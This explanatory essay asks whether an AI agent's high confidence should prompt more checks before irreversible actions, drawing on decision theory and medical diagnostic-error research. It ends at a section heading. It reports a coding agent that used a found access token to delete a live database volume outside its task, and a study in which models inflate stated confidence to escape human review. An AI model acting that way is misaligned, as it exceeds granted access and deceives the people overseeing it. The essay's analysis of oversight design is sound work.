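# Whether a model's high confidence should trigger more scrutiny in agentic decisions

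## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI agent is a language model that acts through tools. It can run code, query a database, send a message or delete a file, working over many steps with little human direction. Developers usually set an agent to go ahead when it is sure, and to check further or ask a person when it is unsure. People in medicine have long worried about the opposite case, in which a doctor feels certain too early and stops looking. The question is whether an agent should treat its own confident conclusion as a reason to gather more evidence before it acts.

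Suppose an agent is investigating a server outage. The service has stopped because the company's account has reached its storage limit and the database can no longer grow. The agent finds a disk volume (a block of storage rented from a cloud provider) that looks abandoned. It is 95% sure that nothing uses the volume and is about to delete it. Deleting the volume will restore the service within minutes if the agent is right, but will destroy somebody's data if it is wrong. *Delete a volume*, a page in the cloud provider Akamai's manual, warns that the deletion "cannot be undone".

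Something close to this happened in April 2026 to a customer of Railway, a company that hosts software. According to Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, a coding agent found an access token on the customer's machine and used it to delete a live volume while trying to fix an unrelated problem. Deletions made through Railway's dashboard could be reversed for 48 hours, but the agent used the programming interface, which deleted the volume immediately. Railway recovered the data and has since extended the 48-hour window to the programming interface. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* reports that the agent later wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only the test copy, and that it had not read the documentation. A model's later account of its own behaviour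 is weak evidence of how confident it was at the time. The incident shows how large the harm can be, but it is unclear whether high confidence contributed to it.

### From evidence to action

AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, describes an autonomous agent as a language model with retrieval, tools and memory, running in a loop of reasoning and acting. The model reads the record so far, picks an action, and adds the resulting observation to the record. Each step therefore depends on the agent's own earlier choices as well as on the world.

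Microsoft gives a worked example for an agent that investigates outages, in which a page that handles orders returns a run of server errors. The agent first tests whether a recent software release caused them, and rejects this because the last release was three days old and the errors began 30 minutes ago. It then tests whether the database is overloaded, and accepts this after finding it at 98% of capacity with queries taking four times as long as normal. It traces the load to a missing index and recommends adding one.

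The agent in that example tested two explanations and stopped at the one that fitted, though it had to stop somewhere. A check is any further step that gathers evidence on a conclusion before the agent acts on it, and each check takes time, money or human attention. In the storage case, the agent could look up when a program last wrote to the volume, or search the configuration files for its name. To commit is to act on the conclusion, and to abstain is to decline to act or to hand the decision to a person. Copying the volume before deleting it is a good idea because it makes a mistake less harmful, but it is not a check, since it provides no evidence about whether anyone uses the data.

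### Where the 95% comes from

An agent's confidence can come from at least three sources, and *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) surveys what each requires.

The simplest way for a developer to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how likely it is to be right, and the model might answer "95%". This takes almost no extra computation and works with any model, including those whose makers give access only to their text output. But the model produces the number the same way as the rest of its text, so the number may not reflect the computation that led to its conclusion. The number can also change depending on what the reader appears to want.

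A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a fragment of one. One method of measuring confidence shows the model a question with its own proposed answer and reads the probability it assigns to the word "True". Many commercial models do not give access to these probabilities. The raw probability of a whole answer can also understate the model's confidence, because the probability is split between different wordings of the same answer, such as "unused" and "nothing is using it".

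The last source is agreement between repeated answers. If the developer asks the same question twenty times and gets the answer that the volume is unused nineteen times, the confidence is 95%, at twenty times the price of asking once. Agreement is harder to count for actions than for answers because, as Lin and colleagues point out, two different database queries can return the same result, and two identical commands can have different effects if the system has changed in between.

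All three test only the model, and testing it more closely will not reveal a fault in a tool it relies on. This matters a good deal in the storage case. Suppose the inventory tool that lists which servers use which volumes is a day out of date. The model may state 95%, put a high probability on "True" and give the same answer twenty times, all based on the same stale list.

An agent's confidence in each step also doesn't determine how confident it should be in the whole plan. The deletion makes sense only if the volume is unused and freeing the space will end the outage, but multiplying those two probabilities can give the wrong answer because they may be related. Lin and colleagues show this with an agent whose two steps each succeed or fail on the same toss of a fair coin. A confidence of 50% in each step is exactly right, and the product is 25%. But the plan works half the time if both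 steps succeed on heads, and never if one needs heads and the other tails.

In what follows, "confidence" means stated confidence unless the text names another source.

### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence can be judged on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches how often the conclusions are right. If an agent is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the conclusions it gives 80% confidence are right, and more generally Pr(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p* for every value of *p* it uses. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right conclusions from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random right conclusion has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

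Suppose three agents each diagnose the same 100 outages, and each gets 80 right.

| Agent | Confidence stated | Right at that confidence | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% on all 100 | 80 of 100 | Yes | 0.5 |
| B | 99% on 80 cases, 95% on 20 | 80 of 80, 0 of 20 | No | 1 |
| C | 95% on 80 cases, 20% on 20 | 76 of 80, 4 of 20 | Yes | 0.875 |

Agent A is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which diagnoses to check because it is the same for all of them. Agent B is badly overconfident, but someone who knew how its confidence relates to its accuracy could separate its correct diagnoses from its wrong ones without error. Agent C is calibrated, and its confidence also helps separate correct diagnoses from wrong ones, though imperfectly.

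A stated confidence of 95% is a sure sign of error from agent B but a fairly good sign of truth from agent C, so the number is of little use without a record of how often that agent has been right when it gave it. Even a well-calibrated agent makes confident errors, meaning wrong conclusions held with high stated confidence. Agent C makes four of them at 95%, exactly the number expected of a calibrated agent.

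### Stopping too soon

Doctors call this worry premature closure, which means accepting a conclusion before the evidence supports it and no longer considering alternatives. UCSF's *Primer 3*, a teaching text on diagnosis, describes a doctor who takes a working diagnosis as final and investigates no further. Every investigation stops with some alternatives untested, and stopping is a fault only if the evidence is still too weak.

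Two related errors are easy to confuse with premature closure. Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first information. Confirmation bias is seeking or interpreting evidence only to support what one already believes. In the storage case, the agent's log would show the difference. Suppose the volume is named "old-backup". An anchored agent later sees that a program wrote to the volume an hour ago but still relies on the name. An agent with confirmation bias keeps investigating but runs only searches that could make the volume look unused. An agent that closes prematurely reads the name, concludes that the volume is unused and runs no more searches.

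In practice these errors overlap. *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study of doctors, describes how a doctor fixes on an early impression and should then adjust it by looking for evidence for and against it. Premature closure ends this adjustment too early, or confirmation bias skews it.

Researchers disagree about whether premature closure explains anything. Al Essa, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Premature closure underlies bias in medical diagnosis in students*, argue that it is a consequence of doctors' confidence in an early, mistaken hypothesis, not a bias in its own right. They measured premature closure by how quickly students read the rest of a case after a misleading clue, and they concede that confirmation bias could also make students read faster. Norman (2026), in *The stories the data can tell*, replies that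 the misleading clue was just another piece of clinical information to the students, so any sound reasoner would shift toward the wrong diagnosis after seeing it.

Norman's objection applies fairly well to agents. If the inventory tool shows no server using the volume, 95% confidence may be reasonable given what the agent has seen. Reconsidering the same evidence would then do little good, and the agent would need evidence from another source. The objection is relevant to debiasing, which covers training, tools or routines meant to reduce systematic errors of judgement. It is especially relevant to cognitive forcing strategies, which are deliberate routines that make a person stop and consider alternatives before reaching a conclusion. Such a routine can help only if the alternatives lead to new evidence or a better reading of the existing evidence.

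### Three rules for checking

Doubt-triggered checking means checking a decision when the model's confidence is low, and confidence-triggered checking means checking it when confidence is high. Stakes-triggered checking bases the choice on how much harm an error would do, regardless of confidence.

Current design guides commonly use low confidence as the trigger for scrutiny. AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP02 Clear confidence indicators and manipulation warnings* advises showing human reviewers the agent's confidence when they have to judge its recommendation, because "a low score suggests the recommendation may be wrong". A Microsoft course teaches engineers to route uncertain agent decisions to reviewers, and a quiz in the course sets the threshold at 0.75. In an AWS example for public agencies, an agent may approve routine renewals of US food benefits only if its confidence reaches 92%. The agent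 with the disk volume, at 95%, would meet both thresholds.

A high-confidence decision might still be stopped by the other limits in those examples. The quiz describes an agent that is 91% confident in approving a $350 return, where any sum above $200 requires human approval. In the food-benefits example, a change in the applicant's income sends the case to a caseworker whatever the confidence score. Both rules are stakes-triggered, or close to it, and are used alongside doubt-triggered ones. AWS's *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows* generalizes the principle, sorting actions by impact and reversibility into those an agent may take alone, those it must report and those that need approval. Microsoft goes further with its outage agent, which by default needs explicit human approval to change anything on a customer's systems. But AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop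 for critical decisions* warns that when everything is sent to human reviewers, they approve actions without properly checking them.

The AWS guide on confidence indicators also gives a reason to distrust low confidence as the trigger for review when the stakes are high. When an agent asks permission for a dangerous action, the reviewer learns little from its confidence, because the agent would not have proposed the action if it had thought it wrong. The guide instead recommends signals from independent systems, such as a detector of unusual behaviour.

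Examples of high confidence triggering scrutiny are much harder to find. The same guide suggests flagging decisions whose confidence score differs significantly from the historical average for that kind of operation, which as written would include unusually high scores as well as low ones. In Microsoft's quiz, a team studies proposals that people rejected despite the agent's confidence being above 0.85, but it does this at the end of the month to correct the agent's instructions, not before the agent acts.

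Checking only when confidence is high has an obvious problem: it would stop the deletion at 95% confidence but allow the same deletion at 60%. A sensible rule would also check when the model is in doubt. Only conclusions of middling confidence would then go unchecked, which is not far from checking everything.

### Three claims in one question

People who say that high confidence should prompt more scrutiny may mean any of three things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

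They may mean that high confidence is itself evidence of error. This is a strong claim, and overconfidence does not establish it. An agent that is right 80% of the time when it states 95% confidence, and 50% of the time when it states 60%, is overconfident at both levels, but its more confident conclusions are still more likely to be right. For the claim to hold, conclusions at 95% would have to be wrong more often than conclusions at lower confidence. If this pattern held across the whole range, AUROC would fall below 0.5.

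Or they may mean that high confidence should routinely trigger a check. This could be right even if the agent's confident conclusions are its most reliable ones. Under a rule that sends every diagnosis below 75% confidence to a person, agent C from the table would hand over its 20 doubtful diagnoses, and the person might catch the mistakes in them. The agent would act on the other 80, including four errors, each made with 95% confidence. Any errors that get past a doubt-triggered rule will be confident ones, because the rule lets only confident conclusions through. But the other 76 diagnoses are correct, and whether it is worth checking all 80 to find the four errors depends on how much effort a check takes, how often it would catch the error and how much harm the error would do.

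The most modest claim is that high confidence should not excuse an agent from checks that are due anyway. It requires only that some confident conclusions are wrong and that some errors are too serious to risk. The agent need not be overconfident, and its confidence need not be a bad sign. On this view, the agent's 95% confidence is no reason to suspect that the volume is in use. The agent checks when the volume was last written to because deletion is permanent, and it would do the same at 70% or 99%.

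## When a check is worth its cost: the theory

Ronald Howard's *Information value theory* (1966) gives a general way to decide whether a check is worthwhile. The value of a check is the expected loss of the best decision the agent can make now, minus the expected loss of the best decision it could make once it had the result. The check is worth running only if the resources it uses are worth no more than this difference. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the result, the check has no value.

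### The value of a check

Suppose that deleting a disk volume somebody needs causes a loss *L* of 1,000, while deleting an unused volume causes no loss. Abstaining causes a loss *A* of 100, because the service stays down until a person deals with it. If *e* is the chance that the agent is wrong to think the volume is unused, deleting at once has an expected loss of *eL*. Without a check, the lowest expected loss the agent can achieve is the smaller of *eL* and *A*. At a calibrated confidence of 95%, *e* is 0.05, so deleting is the better choice, with an expected loss of 50.

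Now give the agent a perfect check, which always reveals whether anything uses the volume. If nothing does, the agent deletes it and loses nothing. If something does, the agent takes the smaller of *L* and *A*. So:

value of a perfect check = min(*eL*, *A*) − *e* × min(*L*, *A*)

At 95% confidence, a check reduces the expected loss from 50 to 5, so the agent should check if the loss from checking, including the delay, is less than 45. At 99.9%, the check is worth only 0.9. If the agent's stated confidence is 95% but it is wrong 40% of the time, its best decision without a check is to abstain, at a loss of 100. The check reduces the expected loss to 40, so it is worth up to 60. If the loss from a wrong deletion is only 10, perhaps because the volume holds temporary files, the check is worth nothing, because the agent should delete even a volume in use rather than lose 100 by abstaining.

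| Calibrated confidence | Value of a check if *L* = 10 | If *L* = 1,000 | If *L* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 90% | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| 95% | 0 | 45 | 95 |
| 99% | 0 | 9 | 99 |
| 99.9% | 0 | 0.9 | 99.9 |
| 99.99% | 0 | 0.09 | 9.99 |

A check is most valuable at the confidence where deleting and abstaining are equally good, which is 90% when *L* is 1,000. Below this point, the agent would abstain without a check, so a check is useful because it might clear the deletion. Higher confidence makes that more likely and the check more valuable. When *L* is 100,000, this point is at 99.9%, so a more confident agent has more reason to check over almost the whole range of confidence levels.

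But this no longer holds as confidence approaches certainty. When *L* is larger than *A*, the value of a check is at most *e*(*L* − *A*), which approaches zero as *e* does. For a calibrated agent with fixed stakes, confidence close enough to certainty therefore lowers the value of a check, and how close it has to be depends on the stakes.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. Suppose the agent searches the configuration files for the volume's name, and the search gives the right answer 90% of the time whether or not the volume is in use. If the agent starts out 95% confident that the volume is unused, a search that finds no use cuts the chance of error from 5% to 0.6%, and one that indicates use raises it to 32%. The agent would delete the volume in the first case and abstain in the second, and the search is worth up to 31.

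At 99% confidence, the same search is worth nothing, even if it is free. A warning would raise the chance of error only to 8%, for an expected loss of 83, and deleting would still be the better choice. A very confident agent needs a stronger check or several independent ones. Two independent searches that both gave a warning would raise the chance of error to 45%, enough to stop the deletion. Together the two searches are worth up to 6.3, although each is worth nothing alone.

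A developer could easily make the mistake of valuing a check by how much it reduces the expected loss from deleting. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* that the average reduction is always zero for an agent that updates its beliefs correctly. In the example at 95%, the check gives reassurance 86% of the time, which lowers the expected loss from deleting to 5.8, and a warning 14% of the time, which raises it to 321. The average is still 50, so all the check's value comes from the option not to delete.

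### Testing thresholds in medicine

Doctors have used a version of this theory for decades. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, considered a doctor who can withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. They derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment without testing if the probability is below the testing threshold, treat without testing if it is above the test-treatment threshold, and order a test only if it is between the two.

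de Rooij, Lynen and colleagues (2023), in *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB*, write out the formulas for a test that costs nothing, and it is easy to add a cost. Let *B* be the net benefit of treating a sick patient, *H* the net harm of treating a healthy one, and *T* the cost or harm of the test itself. The test's sensitivity, *Se*, is the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, *Sp*, is the share of healthy patients it clears. Then:

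treatment threshold, with no test available = *H* / (*H* + *B*)

testing threshold = [(1 − *Sp*)*H* + *T*] / [(1 − *Sp*)*H* + *Se* × *B*]

test-treatment threshold = [*Sp* × *H* − *T*] / [*Sp* × *H* + (1 − *Se*)*B*]

In the storage case, "the volume is unused" is the disease and deletion is the treatment. Deleting an unused volume avoids the loss of 100 from abstaining, so *B* is 100. Deleting a volume in use causes a loss 900 greater than abstaining, so *H* is 900. Without a check, the agent should delete when its confidence that the volume is unused is above 90%. With a perfect check that adds a loss of 10, it should check between 10% and 98.9% and delete without checking above that, which is doubt-triggered checking with thresholds calculated from the losses.

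The thresholds depend heavily on the stakes. Boyles and colleagues, cited by de Rooij and colleagues, estimated thresholds for tuberculosis in patients with HIV from clinicians' choices in hypothetical cases. Testing was worthwhile when the probability of tuberculosis was between 8.2% and 97% for a stable hospital patient, but only between 0.08% and 23% for an unstable one. A doctor who thinks tuberculosis is 50% likely should therefore test the stable patient but treat the unstable one at once, because missing the disease would do the unstable patient much more harm. Higher stakes can be a reason to act on less evidence when the danger comes from doing nothing.

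All of this depends on numbers for the harms, and people disagree about those. In the studies that de Rooij and colleagues review, clinicians mostly said they would not treat tuberculosis below a probability of 20% to 50%, while calculations from expected harms put the threshold at 2% to 3%. In *Dual Processing Model for Medical Decision-Making*, Tsalatsanis, Hozo and colleagues (2015) argue that doctors also weigh how much they would regret each kind of mistake. In their model, a doctor who decides purely by intuition has no use for a test, because the doctor considers only "treat" or "don't treat" and has no probability for the test to change.

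### Three responses to rising stakes

Wang and colleagues apply the theory to agents that act on stored memories. In their main example, an agent has a sixty-day-old memory of a customer's shipping address, with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent should send routine documents without confirming the address. Before sending something valuable, it should confirm the address, and if it can't, it should not send the item. The memory is the same in both cases, so no score computed from the memory alone can determine whether the agent should confirm the address.

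They then prove more generally that, if the check is reliable enough and the loss from running it is small enough, the best response moves from proceeding, to checking, to declining without a check as the loss from a wrong action rises. This result assumes that the agent's belief, the loss from abstaining and the quality of the check stay fixed.

The configuration search shows how this works. Suppose it costs 10, and the agent is at a calibrated 95%.

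| Loss from a wrong deletion | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below about 533 | Delete |
| About 533 to 15,200 | Search, then delete or abstain depending on the result |
| Above about 15,200 | Abstain without searching |

At the top end, where a loss of 15,200 is at risk, even a reassuring search leaves a 0.6% chance of error. Deleting after reassurance therefore still has an expected loss of about 88, only slightly below the 100 from abstaining, so the search saves too little to cover its cost. Wang and colleagues show that a perfect check stays worthwhile at any higher stakes, as long as it costs less than (1 − *e*)*A*, which is 95 here.

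This is a problem for a simple stakes-triggered rule, under which more potential harm always means more checking. Some actions are so dangerous that an agent with only weak checks should hand them to a person immediately. The result assumes that the loss from abstaining stays the same as the stakes rise. In an outage that threatens lives, that loss would rise too, and the agent might have to act or keep checking.

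### Pandora's Box

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) studies the same choice in a version of the Pandora's Box problem from economics. One of several boxes contains a prize worth 1, and the agent knows the probability that each box holds it. The agent can commit to a box, which ends the game, or look inside one first. Each look multiplies the eventual reward by a discount factor γ, so with γ = 0.95 each look reduces the reward by 5%. Under the paper's rule, the agent commits to the most likely box once its probability is above γ, and otherwise looks inside that box.

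The rule is exact with two boxes. A look in either box reveals where the prize is, so it guarantees a reward of γ, while committing to a box with probability *q* gives an expected reward of *q*. With more boxes, finding one empty leaves doubt about the rest, so a look is worth less than γ. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25%, and γ is 0.6. Committing gives an expected reward of 0.5 and looking first gives 0.48, so the agent should commit even though 0.5 is below γ. Ding and colleagues also give the exact method, which works backwards from the last box and compares the values of committing and looking at each step.

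An agent that chooses an empty box in this game wins nothing, but it isn't penalized. If a wrong choice instead causes a loss *h*, an agent facing two boxes should commit only when *q* exceeds (γ + *h*) / (1 + *h*). If the loss is ten times the prize and γ is 0.95, the threshold rises from 95% to 99.5%.

Under the rule, the agent also looks first in the box it thinks most likely. So even in a model where low confidence is the reason to check, the agent should check its leading hypothesis.

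### When confidence outruns the evidence

The calculations so far make only a weak case for checking an agent more when it is nearly certain, but they assume that its confidence is calibrated. The most obvious argument for more scrutiny at high confidence is that this assumption is often false.

Consider again the agent that reports 95% confidence but is wrong 40% of the time. Without a check, a well-informed agent would abstain, and compared with abstaining the check was worth 60. The overconfident agent would instead delete, for an expected loss of 400. A perfect check would reduce that loss to 40, so for this agent it is worth 360. But the agent would calculate the check's value as 45, based on its stated confidence, and so would skip a check that costs 50.

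Overconfidence does the most damage at high stated confidence because that is when the agent acts. An agent with the same true error rate but a stated confidence of 60% would abstain even without a check, so the check would be worth only 60. Overconfidence is therefore a reason to check confident conclusions, at least until someone measures how often they are wrong. After that, the developer can replace the stated 95% with 60% and apply the ordinary thresholds. Ding and colleagues rescale their model's stated confidence in this way, based on its past answers, before using it.

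The way developers train agents could make overconfidence worse. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) models an agent that earns one reward for accurate confidence and another for completing tasks without human approval. If approval depends on stated confidence, the agent gains by overstating it. Suppose the agent needs no approval when it reports at least 95% confidence, the penalty for inaccuracy is the square of the gap between its stated confidence and its true chance of success, and acting without approval earns 0.04 on the same scale. An agent whose true chance of success is between 75% and 95% then does best by reporting 95%. In the paper's experiments, open-weight models inflated their stated confidence as the theory predicted.

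In this example, the dishonest reports would all be exactly at the threshold, because going higher would only increase the penalty. A report of 99% would be honest. The incentive is therefore a reason to distrust scores just high enough to avoid review, rather than all high scores.

Philosophers also debate whether it makes sense to double-check something you already believe. In *Inquiry and Belief* (2019), Jane Friedman argues that a person should not keep investigating a question while believing an answer to it. In *Why Double-Check?* (2022), Elise Woodard replies that people can rationally double-check even what they know, because doing so can make their belief more certain or less likely to give way to misleading evidence later.

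Resilience helps distinguish an agent that states 95% confidence after glancing at the inventory list from one that states the same confidence after reading six months of access logs. If both are calibrated, a perfect check is worth 45 to each. But the first agent can still read the logs with little effort, while the second has already used that check. Thin evidence is a reason to check because good checks are still available, and because confidence based on so little is more likely to be miscalibrated.

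### Ignoring the result

Even a good check is useless if the agent dismisses the result. Suppose an agent is 99.9% sure that the volume is unused, and the configuration search suggests otherwise. If the agent trusts its initial confidence, its estimated chance of error rises from 0.1% to only 0.9%, and it deletes the volume anyway. An overconfident agent may therefore be the least likely to change its decision after a check, even though it may need the check most.

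Saul Kripke's dogmatism paradox, from *On Two Paradoxes of Knowledge* (2011), takes this to an extreme. If I know that something is true, then any evidence against it must be misleading. I don't want to be misled, so it seems I should resolve to ignore any such evidence. But that would justify anyone in ignoring evidence against anything they know, which is clearly wrong. Gilbert Harman's reply in *Thought* (1973) is that once I have seen the new evidence, I may no longer know the thing, and then I am not entitled to call the evidence misleading.

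If an agent's stated 95% confidence is calibrated, there is still a 5% chance that its conclusion is wrong, and a check is useful only because it can catch those cases. An agent that explains away every warning loses that benefit. A developer who doesn't trust the agent's confidence should therefore decide in advance what result stops the action, for instance by blocking the deletion if any program wrote to the volume in the past month.

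### Picking the option that looks best

An agent often compares many options and takes the one with the highest score. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that the chosen option will on average turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This is because the highest estimate is likely to be one that happened to be too high.

Suppose three options have the same true value, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates will overstate the true value by 0.85 on average, and with ten options by 1.54. The effect is smaller when the true values differ. Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) reports an average overstatement of 0.54 for three options spaced one standard deviation apart, correcting the original paper's figure of 0.22.

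Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) give a short proof that the chosen option's overestimate, meaning its estimate minus its true value, averages zero or more. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased.

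If an agent compares ten volumes and picks the one that looks most clearly abandoned, that selection is a good reason to distrust its 95% only if the scores are raw estimates. Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with what the decision-maker knew beforehand, which pulls extreme estimates back towards the typical value, and then to choose by the adjusted figures. Ben-Haim notes that their proof that this removes the optimizer's curse depends on starting with the right probabilities. If the agent's 95% already takes into account all the evidence about all ten volumes, it needs no further discount for being the highest of the ten.

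Calibration is best measured on the conclusions the agent chooses, because an agent might be well calibrated on randomly chosen volumes but overconfident about the ones it proposes to delete.

The curse may also affect which option is best. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines nine boxes of 45 coins with very unreliable labels, and a tenth box with a reliable label of 50. The highest of the unreliable labels is 60, and anyone who believes it gets 45 coins. Another commenter concludes that "it will be wise to scrutinize the high-expectance choices most". That fits the Pandora's Box rule, because checking the leading option is usually what can change the decision. But this explains where to check more than whether to check at all.

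### Errors that nothing else catches

When a rule checks only the decisions a model doubts, the errors it misses are all confident ones, as with agent C's four errors. This alone proves very little, since it would be true even if the developer had set the threshold perfectly.

The argument is stronger when based on what an extra check would add. Suppose a person reviews every deletion below 90% confidence, catches nine in ten mistakes and never blocks a correct deletion. The agent can make one additional perfect check. On a conclusion at 80%, that check is worth 18, because the reviewer would catch most of the errors anyway. On a conclusion at 95%, it is worth the full 45, because no one reviews it. The extra check is therefore more valuable at 95%, even though the conclusion at 80% is four times as likely to be wrong.

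So if low confidence already triggers a review, that can be a reason to aim new checks at confident conclusions. This depends on how well the reviewers catch mistakes. If they approve everything without looking, a conclusion at 80% confidence is as unprotected as one at 95%, and more likely to be wrong. It also depends on how much harm gets past the other safeguards. If the provider keeps deleted volumes for 48 hours and somebody would notice the mistake in that time, *L* is much smaller, and a check before deletion may no longer be justified.

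### Random audits

All these calculations need the true error rate at high confidence, but a developer whose agent checks only when in doubt may never learn it. Some mistakes become obvious when a service breaks, but if the agent wrongly deletes an archive that nobody opens for a year, the deletion looks like a success until then. The only reliable way to learn how often the agent is right when it is 95% confident is to check some of those conclusions, even when the expected benefit of an individual check doesn't justify the effort.

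Auditing confident conclusions can be well worth the cost. Suppose a perfect check costs 60. If the agent's 95% confidence is calibrated, each check is worth only 45, so it wastes 15, and auditing twenty conclusions wastes 300. A calibrated agent should have about one error in those twenty. If the agent is actually wrong 40% of the time, the audits should find about eight errors, and the developer can make it abstain. Deleting would then have an expected loss of 400, while abstaining costs 100, so the change would save 300 on every later decision, or 300,000 over a thousand decisions. The expected saving covers the 300 wasted even if the chance of such bad miscalibration is only one in a thousand.

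Very high confidence is much harder to test. As a rule of thumb, if *n* random checks find no errors, the developer can be 95% sure that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. Sixty error-free checks would support a claim of 95% accuracy, but it takes about 3,000 to support 99.9%. Similarly, Lovén and colleagues find that the number of cases needed to detect inflated confidence grows with the inverse square of the inflation, so detecting half as much inflation takes roughly four times as many cases.

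The audits have to be random, because an agent that chose which conclusions to submit could leave out the kind it gets wrong. Randomness may also help with incentives. Lovén and colleagues cite Chen and colleagues (2014), who showed that forecasters will report honestly if the decision-maker sometimes chooses at random and adjusts the scores to compensate. But Lovén and colleagues say this remedy isn't available in their own model, because the agent's reward comes from being allowed to act and the developer can't adjust that reward in the same way. Audits would still reveal inflated confidence, even if they didn't remove the agent's reason for inflating it.

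This argument assumes less than the other arguments for checking confident conclusions. It holds even if the agent is perfectly calibrated, because nobody would know that without checking. But it justifies checking only a sample of those conclusions, and the sample can shrink as the record of checks grows, provided the model and its tasks stay the same.

### The regress objection

If an agent literally followed the rule that high confidence calls for a check, it would never delete anything it had good reason to delete, because each reassuring check would lead to another. For example, if the agent is 95% confident, a reassuring configuration search raises its confidence to 99.4%, so the rule requires another check. If that check is independent and also reassuring, confidence rises to 99.9%, and the rule requires yet another.

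A warning that lowers the agent's confidence to 68% has an equally strange effect, because the agent is then free to go ahead with the deletion. The literal rule permits a deletion when the evidence turns against it, even though it blocks one whenever the evidence supports it.

Confidence-triggered checking therefore needs a stopping rule. Howard's theory has one, which is to stop when no further check, or combination of checks, is worth its cost. After one reassuring search, a second search of the same quality could not change the decision by itself. A simpler rule is to require one check from an independent source before any irreversible action, and then to act on the result. The agent would read the access log after consulting the inventory list, and if the two agreed, it would delete the volume at 99.4% confidence without investigating why its confidence was so high.

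## Doctors who stop looking too soon: case reviews and experiments

Few doctors calculate the value of another test before deciding whether to order it. Most stop looking when a diagnosis seems good enough. Researchers have studied for decades how often doctors stop too early and whether confidence is the cause. Much of the evidence comes from cases already known to involve errors.

In *Diagnostic error in internal medicine*, Graber, Franklin and Gordon (2005) collected 100 diagnostic errors from autopsies, hospitals' quality reviews and voluntary reports. Ninety involved injury, including 33 deaths. They read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and listed everything that contributed to each error. Faults in the doctor's thinking contributed to 74 cases, and problems in the hospital, such as inefficient procedures and poor communication, contributed to 65. The most common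 cause was premature closure, which means no longer considering other diagnoses after reaching an initial one, and lack of knowledge was uncommon.

Later papers have treated this as a general fact about doctors. *Diagnostic errors by medical students*, for instance, calls premature closure the most common reason for doctors' mistakes. The review supports a weaker claim. In the 93 cases where somebody or something was at fault, the researchers found 548 contributing factors, or nearly six per case, so the most common factor need not have been the decisive one. *Failure to demonstrate effects of interruptions on diagnostic reasoning* gives figures from the review showing that only 28 of the 100 errors had purely cognitive causes. In another 46, the doctor's thinking and the hospital's failings both contributed. A doctor who stopped looking in one of those cases might have kept going if a colleague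 had passed on a test result.

Kunitomo, Harada and Watari (2022), in *Cognitive biases encountered by physicians in the emergency room*, asked doctors in Japan about their most memorable diagnostic error in an emergency room and gave them a list of ten biases to choose from. Of the 387 doctors, 22.5% blamed overconfidence, 21.2% confirmation bias, 12.4% availability bias (overrating a diagnosis because it comes easily to mind) and 11.4% anchoring.

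Premature closure came up less often than in earlier studies. Kunitomo and colleagues suggest this is because doctors recalled cases they had struggled with, which seems right, since a doctor who settles on a diagnosis immediately doesn't struggle. The overconfidence figure is also hard to interpret, because one of the survey's examples is trusting the previous doctor's judgement too much, which is not the same as giving one's own diagnosis a high probability. The doctors also had many other explanations available, as 43.2% mentioned working hours, 27.1% mentioned fatigue, and about three quarters of the errors happened on the night shift.

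### The quick diagnoses that were right

Reviews of errors leave out every case in which a doctor stopped early and was right. Suppose doctors see 1,000 patients. They diagnose 800 quickly and get 40 wrong, and they investigate the other 200 at length and get 20 wrong. A review of the 60 errors would find early stopping in two thirds of them, even though the quick diagnoses were wrong half as often as the slow ones.

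That comparison wouldn't show that quick diagnosis is justified either, because doctors presumably spend longer on harder cases. To find out whether stopping early causes errors, a researcher needs to know what would have happened to similar patients if their doctors had kept looking.

A Swiss study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, partly avoids the problem of reviewing only errors by starting from admissions. Two clinicians reviewed the records of 347 patients in random order and found at least one diagnostic error in 52 (15%). In 40 of those 52, a failure to consider the correct diagnosis contributed to the error. But doctors may also have considered only one diagnosis for many of the other 295 patients and been right. Failing to consider a diagnosis also differs from closing early, since a doctor can keep looking for days without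 thinking of the right disease.

Another problem is that reviewers usually know how the case ended. Zwaan, Monteiro and colleagues (2017), in *Is bias in the eye of the beholder?*, tested how much this matters by asking 37 doctors to look for cognitive biases in eight written cases. They recruited the doctors from the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine, whose members have a special interest in diagnostic errors. Even these doctors identified twice as many biases when the outcome implied that the diagnosis had been wrong, and they couldn't agree on whether any particular bias was present.

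A reviewer who writes "premature closure" in the file of a patient who died may be describing the outcome more than the doctor's reasoning. The doctor may still have stopped looking too soon, but to show this, the reviewer would need to judge the file without knowing the outcome, and ideally a second reviewer would independently agree.

### How often certain doctors are wrong

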